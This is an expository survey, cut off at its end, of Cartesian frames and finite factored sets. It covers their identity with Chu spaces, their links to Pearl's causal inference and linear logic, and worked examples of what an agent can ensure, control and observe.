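# Cartesian frames and Chu spaces, finite factored sets and causal discovery

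## The two frameworks and the question of prior mathematics

Cartesian frames and finite factored sets are two mathematical frameworks for reasoning about agents, choices and time. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced artificial intelligence safe, introduced Cartesian frames in 2020 and finite factored sets in 2021. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for an agent, a set of possible states for an environment, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair of option and state. A finite factored set is a finite set of possibilities with a chosen way of describing each one by independent coordinates. The coordinates that each fact depends on determine which facts come before others and which are independent of each other.

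Both frameworks are closely related to older mathematics. A Cartesian frame is the same object as a Chu space, which category theorists have studied since about 1979. Finite factored sets were inspired by computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of how to infer causes from statistical data, and they do much of the same work without his graphs. It is therefore not obvious how much of either framework is new, or in what sense.

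### The agent's boundary

A common way to model an agent is as a box that receives an observation from its environment at each step and sends back an action. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealization of a learning agent, has this form. The model is convenient, but whoever uses it has to decide in advance where the agent ends and the environment begins. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, and nothing in physics determines that boundary.

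Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, identifies some problems with the signal-exchanging model. Before any analysis can start, the modeller must decide what counts as output, such as whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words. The model also has no good way to represent agents that overlap, such as a company and one of its departments. Garrabrant keeps the split between agent and environment but treats it as one "frame" among many that a modeller can place on the same set of possible worlds. Inputs, outputs and time, which the older model assumes, can then be derived from the frame.

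*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a driver choosing between a seaside road and a highway, with the weather as the environment. Each matrix entry stands for a resulting world, labelled by how much the driver likes it.

| | Rainy | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This is an ordinary decision table. Decision theorists would ask which row the driver should choose. Garrabrant studied only what the agent could do, leaving aside what it should do or will do. The entries need not be numbers, and in most uses they are possible worlds with no preferences attached.

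The plan for deriving notions like time from such a table came from game theory and statistics. Game theorists describe a game in extensive form, as a tree that records who moves when and what each player knows, or in normal form, as a table of complete strategies and their results. Converting the tree to the table is routine, but Garrabrant wanted to go the other way and recover something like the tree from patterns in the table. Pearl had done something comparable with statistics by recovering a diagram of causes from a joint probability distribution (the probability of every combination of values of some variables). *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* sums up the project as applying "reasoning like Pearl's to objects like game theory's, with a motivation like Hutter's".

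### The choice of variables

Finite factored sets began with an objection to Pearl's assumption that someone has already divided the situation into variables. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, argues that Pearl's approach depends heavily on this assumption, and gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom. The doctor's later reasoning about causes may then rest on the wrong variables, and no amount of data about those variables will reveal the mistake. Rohin Shah, in a newsletter summary, compared the work to deep learning, in which a neural network learns the relevant features of its data, so nobody has to design them.

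An obvious remedy is to start with a bare set of outcomes and consider every variable definable on it. Even four outcomes allow 15 different variables, if those that carry the same information are counted once. But many of these variables are functions of others, and Pearl's method of inferring causes from observational data handles such variables badly. Garrabrant designed factored sets to treat all the variables alike.

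This complaint is related to the earlier one about agents. In the talk that introduced factored sets, transcribed in MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant said the main goal was a theory of agents embedded in the environment they are optimizing. He described inference from data as the most concrete application but not the most exciting one. The list of future work includes a successor to Cartesian frames.

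### Chronology

Garrabrant posted the introduction to Cartesian frames on 22 October 2020, after developing the ideas for about a year. Eleven more posts followed, the last of which, on 11 November, was about time. The transcript of the factored sets talk appeared on 23 May 2021. In June, AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, opened with how factored sets relate to Pearl's work.

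Two papers came out in September 2021. *Cartesian Frames*, which Garrabrant wrote with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, presents a fragment of the 2020 material to philosophers. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* contains the full definitions and proofs behind the May talk. The most recent restatement, *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, December 2024), recasts the models built from factored sets in the more familiar language of random variables. A factored space model is a product of finite sets together with a function from that product to the possible observations.

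### Some basic concepts

A **function** assigns to each element of one set exactly one element of another. For example, the average of a list of numbers is a function of the list. Anyone who has the list can compute the average, but the list generally can't be worked out from the average alone.

The **Cartesian product** of several sets is the set of all ways to pick one element from each. The product of two two-sided coins' sets of sides has four elements. The driver's table is a function on the product of a set of two roads and a set of three kinds of weather, so it has six entries.

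A **partition** divides a set into non-empty parts that do not overlap and together cover the whole set. For instance, {0, 1, 2, 3} can be split into small numbers {0, 1} and large numbers {2, 3}. A partition can play the role of a variable, with each part as one value. According to MIRI's transcript, one can also think of a partition as a question about a hidden element, such as whether the number is small or large. One partition is finer than another if it makes every distinction the other makes, so the answer to the finer question determines the answer to the coarser one.

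The **common refinement** of two partitions is the coarsest partition that is finer than both. It makes every distinction that either one makes and no others. The common refinement of small/large and even/odd is {0}, {1}, {2}, {3}, because size and parity together determine the number. Here each combination of size and parity picks out exactly one number, which is what it means for the two partitions to factor the set.

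Two variables are **independent** when learning the value of one gives no information about the other. In symbols, P(x and y) = P(x) · P(y) for every value x of one and y of the other. If the four numbers above are equally likely, then "small and even" has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 times 1/2, and the same holds for the other combinations. Now suppose 0 and 3 have probability 0.4 each, and 1 and 2 have 0.1 each. Small and even each still have probability 1/2, but "small and even" has probability 0.4, so the variables are dependent. The partitions are the same in both cases, so whether they are independent depends on the probabilities. A central question for factored sets is when the structure of a set can guarantee independence.

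**Conditional independence** is independence once a third variable is known. It holds when P(x and z) · P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) · P(z) for all values. The 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues contains examples of conditioning removing dependence and creating it. If a quantity equals the average of a list of measurements plus some unrelated noise, the quantity and the list are generally dependent. Given the average, they become independent, because the list provides no further information about the quantity. In contrast, two fair coins are independent, but someone who learns that they match can infer the second result from the first. With x and y both "heads" and z "the coins match", the left side of the equation is 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16, while the right side is 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8. The definitions for factored sets become more complicated when they have to allow for conditioning, because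 conditioning can create dependence.

A **category** is a collection of objects and arrows between them, called **morphisms**. Arrows that meet end to end combine into a single arrow, and how you group the arrows in a chain doesn't change the result. Every object also has an arrow to itself that leaves any arrow it combines with unchanged. Sets form a category with functions as the morphisms. Mathematicians use categories to study how objects relate to each other without looking inside them.

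Cartesian frames form a category too, but a morphism between frames is a pair of functions in opposite directions. Suppose the driver discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. There is a morphism from the old frame to the new one whose forward function sends each old road to itself in the new frame, and whose backward function sends each kind of weather in the new frame to itself in the old. Taking an old road in the weather that the backward function supplies must give the same result as taking the corresponding new road in the weather that function was given. For example, Seaside in the rain is worth 1 in both frames. There is no morphism from the new frame to the old one, because the country road would have to correspond to a row of sixes, and the old table has none.

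### Two kinds of overlap

Garrabrant wrote in the introductory post that Cartesian frames "are exactly Chu spaces". He gave them a new name because he was using a specific interpretation about agency, "which also highlights different mathematical questions". The name refers both to the Cartesian separation of agent from world and to the Cartesian product on which each frame's function is defined.

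In the 2021 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the ability to define morphisms between frames as one of the framework's novel strengths. This is new compared with the decision tables that philosophers use, which do not normally come with morphisms, but not compared with Chu spaces, whose standard morphisms are the same pairs of functions. The paper's other claim is that the framework offers a new way to model agents inside other agents. That claim concerns what one can do with the category, so the identity with Chu spaces does not settle it.

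The overlap between factored sets and Pearl's theory is looser. Garrabrant names Pearl as the inspiration but says the formal approach is quite different. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper, though, that much of the structure has counterparts in causal modelling. In Pearl's structural causal models, every variable is likewise a function of independent background variables, and one can convert any causal graph into a factored space model with the same independence properties. How much the new formalism adds is therefore an open question.

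David Reber, from a machine learning group at the University of Chicago, wrote that factored sets seemed "to be reinventing causal representation learning", and that the wider field seemed to be ahead on the framework's own goals. Causal representation learning is the attempt to find causal variables in raw data, such as the positions of objects in an image. Reber was commenting on Stephen Casper's *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, a post about AI safety researchers renaming and repeating outside work. He had already asked in *Using Finite Factored Sets for Causal Representation Learning?* (2023) about combining the two subjects.

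Another commenter looked at the survey Reber had linked, found nothing in it resembling factored sets, and asked for a specific passage. Reber then narrowed the claim, saying that factored sets were a distinct theoretical framework but addressed a question many academics were already working on, and that the posts about them did not mention that literature. The narrower criticism concerns scholarship and the odds of finding something new, and does not dispute the definitions or theorems. The 2024 paper partly answers this criticism by discussing causal representation learning and comparing factored space models with several earlier approaches to variables that determine one another.

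### Four ways to contribute

It helps to separate four things that a framework of this kind might add, because evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

- **A new object** is a structure that nobody had defined before. By Garrabrant's own account Cartesian frames do not qualify. For factored sets the answer depends on how much one makes of the difference between a set with chosen partitions and an ordinary Cartesian product.
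- **A new reading of a known object** gives existing mathematics a different meaning. Treating one side of a Chu space as an agent's options is an example. A reading earns its keep if it prompts questions that people who already knew the object had not asked.
- **A new definition or theorem** can concern an object of any age. Candidates include the definition of a subagent, and the theorem that extends a classical result about causal graphs to variables that are functions of one another.
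- **A new method** makes it possible to do something that earlier methods could not. Garrabrant claimed this for factored sets in the May 2021 talk, with an example in which data on just two binary variables reveal which comes first.

The example with two binary variables shows why the categories should be kept separate. In the 2024 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues cite existing work that infers causes from the independence of functions of variables, and note that this work covers only two binary variables. A general theory that includes this case could be new even if the inference in the example is not.

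## Chu spaces and their earlier uses

To build a Chu space over a set W, take two sets, A and E, and a function, written ·, that assigns an element of W to every pair of an element of A and an element of E. The Chu space is the triple (A, E, ·). One can picture it as a matrix with a row for each element of A, a column for each element of E, and an element of W in every cell. The driver's table, for example, is a Chu space over the numbers. The definition gives the rows and columns no meaning, and Garrabrant added the interpretation in terms of an agent and its environment.

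### Morphisms

A morphism from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g : A → B and h : F → E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

The left side is an entry of the first matrix and the right side is an entry of the second. For the driver, the first matrix is the old table, with only the seaside road and the highway. The second includes the country road:

| | Rainy | Cloudy | Sunny |
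|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The morphism described earlier, which matches each old road and each kind of weather with itself, must satisfy six equations. The seaside road gives 1 = 1, 5 = 5 and 7 = 7, and the highway gives 5 = 5 three times. The row of sixes appears in none of the equations because g sends nothing to it.

There are 9 possible choices of g and 27 of h, and only two of the 243 pairs are morphisms. In the other morphism, g sends both old roads to the highway and h sends every kind of weather to cloudy, so all six equations are 5 = 5. This morphism uses only the old table's entries for cloudy weather, so a morphism does not always embed one table in another.

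Garrabrant thinks of a morphism as an interface that lets the agent of one frame act in another. The agent picks a row, g translates it into a row of the new frame, and h translates the new frame's environment back into one in the original frame. The second agent can therefore guarantee anything the first can. For example, if every entry in row a is at least 5, so is every entry in row g(a), because each equals some entry in row a.

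The equation requires the results to be equal, so the highway cannot map to the country road, even though the driver prefers the country road in all weather. De Paiva's work from 1988 onward used related categories with an inequality in place of the equation, as de Paiva and Pratt explain in their *Preface* (2006) to a journal volume on Chu spaces. A similar change here would let the highway map to the country road, since 5 ≤ 6. Cartesian frames keep the equation, which makes sense if the entries are unranked worlds.

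### Duals and duplicates

The dual of a Chu space is its transpose, with the rows and columns swapped. Taking the dual twice returns the original, and a morphism from C to D becomes a morphism from D\* to C\*, where the star marks the dual. In the dual of the driver's table, the kinds of weather are the options and the roads are the circumstances. This is mathematically just as good a frame as the original, since only the interpretation makes one side an agent.

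Two rows are duplicates if they agree in every column, and two columns are duplicates if they agree in every row. A Chu space without duplicates is biextensional. Merging all the duplicates in a Chu space produces its biextensional collapse. Two Chu spaces are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are the same apart from labels.

Suppose the driver starts to distinguish the left lane of the highway from the right lane. The table gains a second row of fives but is still biextensionally equivalent to the original. Garrabrant and colleagues justify this in the 2021 paper by arguing that two acts with the same outcome in every state are the same act as far as the agent is concerned. The equivalence depends on how much detail the entries contain, since the two rows would differ if the entries recorded which lane the car was in.

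### Four operations and linear logic

Four ways of combining Chu spaces come from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Linear logic treats a premise as a resource that a proof uses up. If a dollar buys a coffee and a dollar buys a tea, someone with one dollar can't conclude that they can buy both. Linear logic therefore has two connectives for "and" and two for "or". Chu spaces are a model of the logic in which each formula corresponds to a space and each connective to an operation on spaces.

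In the sum, C ⊕ D, the agent chooses which of two frames to act in. Its rows are the rows of C together with the rows of D, and its columns are pairs with one column from each. Suppose the country road is worth 6 if it is clear and 2 if there are roadworks, whatever the weather. The sum of the old driver's table and this one-row table is:

| | Rainy, clear | Rainy, roadworks | Cloudy, clear | Cloudy, roadworks | Sunny, clear | Sunny, roadworks |
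|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The columns are pairs because the environment must have a state for either choice. In the product, C & D, the environment determines which frame the agent is in, so the agent needs a plan for both. In this example the product has two rows, (1, 5, 7, 6, 2) and (5, 5, 5, 6, 2). The first three columns are the weather and the last two are the state of the country road. The product is also the dual of the sum of the two frames' duals.

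This matches how proofs work in linear logic. A proof of C ⊕ D proves one of the two, and the prover chooses which. A proof of C & D must provide a way to prove either one, because whoever uses the proof chooses which.

The tensor, C ⊗ D, puts two agents on a team. In linear logic it means having both C and D, each from its own resources. The team's options are pairs (a, b) of one option from each member. Each column is a morphism from C to D\*, a pair of functions g : A → F and h : B → E with b ⋆ g(a) = a · h(b). Here g gives the environment that D's agent faces for each option of C's agent, and h gives the environment that C's agent faces for each option of D's agent. The equation requires g and h to yield the same world for every pair (a, b).

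Garrabrant works through an example in *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, a post from 2020. Jack, Kate and Luke each vote for or against having a party, and a world is a list of who voted for it. Jack's frame has two rows for his vote and four columns for the votes of the other two, and Kate's frame has the same form. There are 16 candidates for g and 16 for h, so there are 256 pairs. If Jack votes for the party, the environment Kate faces must include his vote, so it is either "Jack" or "Jack and Luke". Each of these choices fixes everything else, so only two pairs work:

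| | Luke against | Luke for |
|---|---|---|
| Jack for, Kate for | Jack, Kate | Jack, Kate, Luke |
| Jack for, Kate against | Jack | Jack, Luke |
| Jack against, Kate for | Kate | Kate, Luke |
| Jack against, Kate against | nobody | Luke |

The two columns are Luke's two possible votes, although Luke was not one of the inputs. The table is the dual of Luke's frame because Luke's environment is the team of Jack and Kate.

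The result is less neat if the worlds record only whether a majority voted for the party. After removing duplicates, Jack's frame has three columns, in which the party fails regardless, depends on Jack, or happens regardless. Kate's frame is identical. Their tensor has six columns, though the two for Luke's possible votes would be enough. In the other four, Jack alone decides, Kate alone decides, or neither vote matters. As Garrabrant explains, the tensor includes every way the two agents could fit into each other's environments, even if some make no sense in the situation being modelled. His later definitions for teams and their members therefore allow tensors with some columns removed.

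The tensor also fails for agents that overlap. Jack's frame tensored with itself has no columns, because no world is consistent with Jack voting both for and against.

The last operation is par, C ⅋ D, the dual of the tensor of the duals. In linear logic it is a kind of "or" that means "if not C, then D". Its rows are the morphisms from C\* to D. Garrabrant found it hard to interpret and did not expect to use it often. Par is trivial if any fact about the world is settled outside both agents. The voting example has no such facts if one agent is the team of Kate and Luke and the other is the team of Jack and Luke. The par of these two teams is the frame of Luke, the member they share.

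All of this mathematics existed before 2020. In *Games semantics for linear logic*, Lafont and Streicher (1991) used the same triples to interpret all the connectives of propositional linear logic. In *Full completeness of the multiplicative linear logic of Chu spaces*, Devarajan, Hughes and colleagues (1999) defined morphisms, duals, biextensional collapse, tensor and par just as Garrabrant does. They also proved that, for the part of linear logic built from tensor, par and duals, without units, proofs in a standard form correspond one to one with certain uniform transformations of Chu spaces over {0, 1}. Garrabrant borrowed the symbols from linear logic and presented the basic results as standard facts. His contribution at this stage was to say what the operations mean for agents.

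### From vector spaces to concurrent processes

Chu spaces began in pure mathematics. In *The Chu Construction*, Barr recalls starting a sabbatical in Zürich in 1975 to study categories that are their own duals. He wanted each category to have a tensor product and a well-behaved way of treating the maps between two objects as another object in the category. He called such categories \*-autonomous (pronounced "star-autonomous") and found only about six examples, most of which took some effort to construct.

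In textbooks on topological vector spaces, Barr found a way to make more \*-autonomous categories. The textbooks used pairs of vector spaces together with a function that combines a vector from each into a complex number. Barr later traced these pairs to George Mackey's thesis, published in 1945. He realized that the construction did not depend on any special property of vector spaces, and that it should turn a very broad class of categories into \*-autonomous ones. Barr's student Po-Hsiang Chu, who needed a master's project, verified the unpleasant details, and the verification became an appendix to Barr's 1979 monograph.

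According to Barr, nearly everyone then forgot the idea, including him. Interest revived in 1987, when several researchers noticed that models of linear logic required \*-autonomous categories. Barr brought Girard a copy of the monograph at a meeting in Colorado that summer.

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, then developed the simplest case, in which A and E are plain sets, into a subject of its own. Much of Pratt's work showed that many other structures can be represented as Chu spaces. A topological space, for example, becomes a matrix with points as rows and open sets as columns, and an entry is 1 when the point lies in the set. A function g from one such space to another is continuous if, for every open set U in the second space, the set h(U) of points that g sends into U is also open. A point x is in h(U) exactly when g(x) is in U, which is the equation for a morphism.

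*The notion of Chu space* (Pratt, 1997) describes Chu spaces as generalized topological spaces in which the columns need not satisfy the closure conditions on open sets and membership can have more than two degrees. With enough degrees, Chu spaces can represent any relational structure, and eight degrees are enough for all groups. *The Stone Gamut* (Pratt, 1995) proposes a two-dimensional map of mathematics based on this representation.

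Cartesian frames are Chu spaces, but so are matrices that represent groups and topologies. A theorem that holds for every Chu space therefore can't capture anything specific to agents unless interpreting the matrix as a Cartesian frame adds something.

Pratt applied the matrix to concurrency, the study of processes that run at the same time. In a model that Vineet Gupta and Pratt developed in 1992, rows are events, columns are states of the process, and an entry shows whether the event has happened in that state. A process with one event has the single row (0, 1). The sum of two such processes has the rows (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1), so each event can happen with or without the other. To require the first event to come before the second, one deletes the column in which only the second has happened, which leaves the rows (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The matrix therefore records the order of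 events without representing time explicitly. Garrabrant also hoped to recover time from a table, but the rows of his table are options instead of events.

### Earlier readings of the two sides

Formal concept analysis is a method for finding categories in data. It starts from a table with objects as rows, attributes as columns and a mark wherever an object has an attribute. This table is a Chu space over {0, 1}. A concept is a set of objects paired with a set of attributes, where the attributes are all those that the objects share and the objects are all those that have every attribute in the set.

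Suppose the driver marks every drive worth at least 5. In the original table, the highway with all three kinds of weather forms one concept, and both roads with cloudy and sunny weather form another. Formal concept analysis sorts objects and has no notion of somebody choosing a row, so taking the first concept to mean that the highway is a safe choice is an interpretation from outside.

Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman arrived at the same triples independently in their 1997 book *Information Flow*. They called the rows tokens (particular things), the columns types (ways of classifying those things) and the morphisms infomorphisms. They asked how one part of a system can carry information about another, as a fuel gauge does about a tank. According to de Paiva and Pratt, the applications included speech acts and reasoning at a distance. The book's subject matter therefore includes agents, but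 its matrix classifies things rather than listing what an agent could do.

One result from this line of work, by the logician Johan van Benthem, is closer to Garrabrant's concerns. It identifies which first-order statements morphisms preserve, based on whether "for all" and "there exists" range over rows or columns. For example, "some row gives at least 5 in every column" carries over from one frame to another along a morphism, as in the earlier argument about guarantees. Van Benthem was studying the transfer of information, but statements of this form were later used to express what an agent can ensure.

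*Big Toy Models* (Abramsky, 2009) applied Chu spaces to physics, with rows for the states of a system and columns for yes/no questions about it. Each entry is the probability of a "yes". For a quantum system, a state is a non-zero vector ψ, a question is a subspace S, and the entry is ‖P ψ‖² / ‖ψ‖², where P projects vectors onto S. Doubling ψ multiplies the numerator and denominator by four, so ψ and 2ψ have identical rows, and the biextensional collapse merges them. This recovers the usual notion of a pure state, in which only the direction of the vector matters. Abramsky also showed that the morphisms correspond exactly to the physically meaningful symmetries of quantum systems.

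He preferred the word "question" to "property" because a question implies an act of asking. This makes the columns more like actions than the attributes in concept analysis are. But his results concern the symmetries of the system and don't cover what the person asking can achieve.

Pratt's 1995 paper *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics* uses Chu spaces to address Descartes' problem of how mind and body can affect each other if they are fundamentally different. The rows stand for body, the columns for mind and the matrix for their interaction. This resembles the split between agent and environment, but it separates two kinds of substance, and an agent in Garrabrant's sense could include parts of both.

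Lafont and Streicher came closest to the idea of two sides that each make a choice. They called the triple a "game", with a set of strategies, a set of co-strategies and an evaluation of each pair. In their terms, the driver's road is a strategy and the weather is a co-strategy. The matrix was therefore read as a two-player game 29 years before Cartesian frames. According to de Paiva and Pratt, Lafont and Streicher's paper was also the first to connect linear logic with games.

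Lafont and Streicher, however, wanted to relate several mathematical notions of duality to the semantics of linear logic, and their players are the two sides of a formula. According to the survey *Games in the Semantics of Programming Languages*, the game models that followed from 1992 went further by representing individual proofs as well as what is provable. None of this required asking whether one player is part of another, or which facts about the world a player controls.

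The economist Vannucci connected Chu spaces with game theory proper in *On Game Formats and Chu Spaces* (2004), arguing that virtually all the standard ways of describing games can be presented as Chu spaces. Another Vannucci paper from that year, *Coalitional Game Forms with Topological Closure Systems*, classified games by the structure of their concepts, in the sense of formal concept analysis.

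Vannucci (2024), in *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces*, gives a fuller treatment and finds it curious that linear logicians had described Chu spaces in the language of two-player games. His own encoding is different. For a game in strategic form, each row lists what every player does, each column is an outcome, and the entry shows whether those choices produce that outcome. If the weather counts as a player, the driver's original table becomes a matrix with six rows, for the combinations of road and weather, and three columns, for the results 1, 5 and 7. Each row has a 1 in only one column. The driver's options are no longer the rows, so the matrix does not separate the driver from the weather.

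Vannucci also covers games described by what each coalition of players can force. The driver can force the result 5 by taking the highway, whatever the weather. Garrabrant calls this ability ensuring an outcome, so the literature on Chu spaces covered such abilities well before 2020. But in Vannucci's games, a coalition is a subset of a fixed list of players. Cartesian frames have no such list, so one has to compare two agents' tables to tell whether one agent is part of the other.

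## What an agent can ensure, control and observe

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant replaced an agent's outputs with the events it can ensure, and its inputs with the events it can observe. He defined both kinds of event using only the frame's matrix.

### The definitions

Let C = (A, E, ·) be a Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds. An event S is a subset of W, such as all the worlds in which it rains. An event is **ensurable** if some row lies wholly inside it, and **preventable** if some row lies wholly outside it:

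Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : some a in A has a · e ∈ S for every e in E}

Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W : some a in A has a · e ∉ S for every e in E}

An event S is **controllable** if it is both ensurable and preventable, meaning that the agent has one option that makes S true and another that makes S false, whatever the environment does.

Observation concerns conditional options. Given two options a₀ and a₁, the agent might also have the option "act as in a₀ if S, and as in a₁ if not". Garrabrant writes if(S, a₀, a₁) for the set of all rows a that fit this description, which means that for every e in E:

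- if a · e ∈ S, then a · e = a₀ · e
- if a · e ∉ S, then a · e = a₁ · e

An event is **observable** if the agent has such a row for every pair of options:

Obs(C) = {S ⊆ W : if(S, a₀, a₁) is non-empty for all a₀, a₁ in A}

Whether S holds depends here on the world that the conditional option itself produces. This detail is what makes control and observation incompatible.

### The umbrella example

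Suppose an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and the weather is either rainy or dry. There are four worlds, ur, ud, nr and nd, where u means umbrella, n means no umbrella, r means rain and d means dry. If the agent can see the weather before deciding, the frame is:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | ur | ud |
| Never carry | nr | nd |
| Carry only if it rains | ur | nd |
| Carry only if it is dry | nr | ud |

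Carrying is the event {ur, ud}. It is controllable because every world in the "always" row belongs to it and no world in the "never" row does. Rain is the event {ur, nr}. Every row contains one rainy world and one dry world, so the agent can neither ensure nor prevent rain.

Rain is observable, however. A row in if(rain, a₀, a₁) must take its first entry from a₀ and its second from a₁. The first entry is always ur or nr, the second is always ud or nd, and the table has a row for each of the four combinations. For example, "always carry if it rains, never carry if not" is the third row.

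Carrying is not observable. If it were, the agent would have an option that matches a₀ ("never carry") when it is carrying the umbrella and a₁ ("always carry") when it isn't. If this option produced ur in the rain, the agent would be carrying the umbrella, so the entry would have to be nr. If it produced nr, the agent would not be carrying it, so the entry would have to be ur. No row can satisfy this condition, even in a larger table.

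The 16 events in this example fall into four groups of four. The controllable events are carrying the umbrella, not carrying it, carrying it exactly when it rains {ur, nd}, and carrying it exactly when it is dry {nr, ud}. The observable events are rain, dry weather, the empty event and W. The agent can prevent but not ensure the events with a single world, and can ensure but not prevent those with three worlds.

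Now delete the two conditional rows:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | ur | ud |
| Never carry | nr | nd |

The agent can still control whether it carries the umbrella, but it can no longer observe rain, because if(rain, always, never) requires the missing row (ur, nd). Only the empty event and W remain observable. The agent also can no longer control whether its umbrella matches the weather.

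The matrix does not record which options are basic. It is natural to choose "always" and "never" and build the other two from them as policies, but one could equally start with "match the weather" and "do the opposite". Always carrying is then the policy of matching the weather if it rains and doing the opposite if it is dry. Garrabrant favours neither description.

### How the sets of events behave

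An agent that can ensure an event can ensure any larger event, but it can't always ensure two events together. With four rows, the agent can ensure that it carries the umbrella, and it can ensure that the umbrella matches the weather. It can't ensure both, because both happen only if it rains. If an agent can observe two events, however, it can also observe their union, intersection and the complement of each. Observation therefore includes everything that follows logically from what the agent observes, unlike the raw sensory data in the usual model of an agent.

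Extra options can only add to what an agent can ensure or control, but they can take away its ability to observe. Suppose the four-row agent gains the option of staying at home, with worlds hr and hd. To observe rain it would now need the row (hr, ud), "stay at home if it rains, go out with an umbrella if not", which isn't in the table. The five rows describe someone who must decide whether to go out before seeing the weather. To observe which of two columns it is in, an agent needs a row for every pairing of an entry from one column with an entry from the other, so this agent would need nine rows.

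*Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, a later post in Garrabrant's sequence, expresses this with the product from linear logic. An event S is observable exactly when the frame is biextensionally equivalent to a product of two frames, one whose worlds are all in S and one whose worlds are all outside S. The umbrella table is the product of a rainy frame and a dry frame, each with two rows and one column.

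Controllable events are less regular than ensurable ones. In the sum of two frames, where the agent chooses which frame to act in, it can ensure exactly what at least one of the two frames' agents could ensure, apart from a degenerate case. Garrabrant originally made the same claim for control, but deleted it after a commenter found a counterexample. Suppose any member of one committee can block a plan, and any member of another can push it through. A member of only one committee can't control whether the plan goes ahead, but someone who can choose which committee to join can, because they can ensure either result.

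### Why control and observation are incompatible

In slides for a talk three days after the introductory post, Garrabrant stated the main result that if E is non-empty, no event is both controllable and observable.

The proof uses the lemma that if S is observable, every column lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it. Suppose instead that some column e has a₀ · e outside S and a₁ · e inside S. Since S is observable, there is a row a in if(S, a₀, a₁). If a · e is in S, it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, it equals a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictions.

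Now suppose S is controllable. Then one row lies wholly inside S and another wholly outside it, so every column contains a world in S and a world outside it. If there is at least one column, the lemma implies that S is not observable.

The theorem requires at least one column because, in a frame with rows but no columns, every event is trivially ensurable, preventable and observable. In a frame with neither rows nor columns, the agent can't ensure anything, so the theorem still holds. The later post proves the slightly stronger version that excludes only frames with rows but no columns.

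The same lemma shows that any event that is both ensurable and observable must be inevitable. If S is ensurable, some row lies wholly inside S, so every column has an entry in S. If S is also observable, the lemma implies that every column lies wholly inside S. The lemma is stronger than the theorem because it rules out any influence over an observable event, including influence too weak to count as control. The lemma's converse fails in the two-row umbrella table, where each column is wholly rainy or wholly dry but the agent can't observe rain.

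Control theory also uses the terms controllability, for whether a system's state can be steered, and observability, for whether that state can be detected from measurements. nLab's *controllability and observability* explains that the two are duals. For a linear system, transposing the matrices turns one into the other. Transposing a Cartesian frame instead turns what the environment controls into what the agent controls. If an agent can observe an event that is neither inevitable nor impossible, the environment controls that event, because some columns lie inside it and others lie outside. But the environment can also control an event the agent can't observe, such as the rain in the two-row table.

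### Observation without an input channel

A Cartesian frame contains no signals, and "the agent observes rain" means only that the agent's set of options is complete in a certain way. The modeller therefore doesn't have to decide whether the input is the light reaching the agent's eye, the sight of wet pavement or a weather forecast. However, this use of "observe" differs from ordinary usage in several cases.

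An agent can know a fact but be unable to act on it. Suppose an office worker must decide in the evening whether to pack an umbrella for the next day, and then sees the rain from the train. The worker knows that it is raining, but the only options are to pack the umbrella or not, so the frame is the two-row table and rain is not observable.

A fact is observable only if the agent can make everything it does depend on that fact. Knowledge that affects only some of what the agent does is not enough, even if the table includes that effect. Suppose the worker can text a friend "rain" or "dry" from the train, and the worlds record the message. There are two ways to pack and four ways to choose a message based on the weather, so the table has eight rows. Rain is still not observable, because the worker can't choose "pack the umbrella and text 'rain' if it rains, leave it and text 'dry' if not".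 Observing rain would require all 16 ways to choose both packing and message based on the weather.

This definition of observable events leaves out what an agent learns partway through a series of decisions. Garrabrant points out that if a frame covers a year of choices, its observable events include only what the agent can condition on at the start of the year. He returned to learning over time in the last post of the sequence.

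The opposite case is an agent with conditional options but no knowledge. An example is someone in a windowless room who can set an automatic umbrella to open always, never, only in rain or only in dry weather. This person has all four rows of the original table and so counts as observing rain, despite never finding out whether it rained.

Garrabrant discusses several extreme cases. A bystander with only one option can observe every event, because mixing that option with itself gives the same option. An all-powerful agent, with one row for each of the four worlds and a single column, observes only the empty event and W, and controls the other 14 events. Garrabrant also adds to the umbrella table a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent can observe the meteor, since its options are all the same in that column, but it controls nothing, because every row now contains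 the meteor world. Assuming there is no meteor deletes the column and restores the agent's control.

Garrabrant accepts that these results are counterintuitive. He explains that the framework is about choices, and its nearest thing to an input is whatever an agent can condition its choices on. This is different from knowledge, so the incompatibility theorem does not conflict with the fact that people can see the umbrellas they are carrying. A person sees that they are carrying an umbrella only after choosing to carry it, so the choice can't depend on what they see. Garrabrant took this as a hint that frames contain a kind of time, in which the facts an agent can observe come before the facts it controls.

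### Older accounts of control

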